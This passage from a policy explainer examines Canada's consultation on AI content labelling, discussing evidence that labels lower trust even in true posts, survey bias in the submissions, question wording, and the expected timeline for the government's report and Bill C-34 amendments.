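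They may be right about AI policy as a whole, but labels on content are a doubtful example. In the experiments on labels, people generally believed labelled posts and headlines less, even true ones. If the government judges labels by whether Canadians trust AI-generated content more, it may decide the labels have failed when they are working as intended. A better measure would be whether labels help people tell true posts from false ones.

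### What do other Canadians think?

The published submissions aren't enough to answer that question. They come from organizations with the time and expertise to write them, and usually with something at stake. AI companies and platforms, unlike the bar association, OpenMedia and the heritage committee, would have to build a watermark or review millions of uploads. Their evidence on cost and feasibility therefore deserves attention, though their motives warrant some suspicion.

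People chose whether to take part in the government's online survey, so even a very large number of responses may not represent Canadians as a whole. A random sample of 1,000 Canadians would give a result within about three percentage points of the true figure 19 times out of 20, if nearly everyone in the sample answered. OpenMedia, a campaign group, drew on its own 2025 AI survey for its submission, and the people who answered it probably care more about AI than most.

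The wording of the questions also matters. The consultation asked whether knowing if AI or a person created something would help people trust what they see online. People can easily say yes because the question mentions no drawbacks. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's survey before the 2025 election measured how much Canadians worried about misleading AI content, not whether they supported a specific remedy.

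A more useful poll would make people choose, for example, between labelling every picture made or edited with AI, including their own holiday photos, and labelling only realistic fakes. It could also ask how many wrongly labelled real photos they would accept to catch more fakes.

### What happens next?

The government has committed to very little. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) identifies five areas for consultation where further action "may be warranted". The department has said it will publish a What We Heard report (Miller Thomson, 2026).

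If this consultation moves at the pace of the previous one, a summary will appear around the turn of the year and a policy decision in the spring of 2027, but the government doesn't have to keep to the same schedule. The department asked the public about the AI strategy in October 2025 and released a summary in early February 2026, along with the task force's reports and submissions received through its online portal, according to Mondaq (2026). The strategy followed in June.

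The government should again publish the submissions it receives. BetaKit noted that the government may use AI to process the survey feedback, and a summary can easily obscure the difference between "label AI content" and "label AI content that could fool people". Readers could check the summary against the written submissions, though not against survey answers that stay private.

The heritage committee may begin amending Bill C-34 early in the new year, possibly before its members have seen what the public told the industry department about labels.
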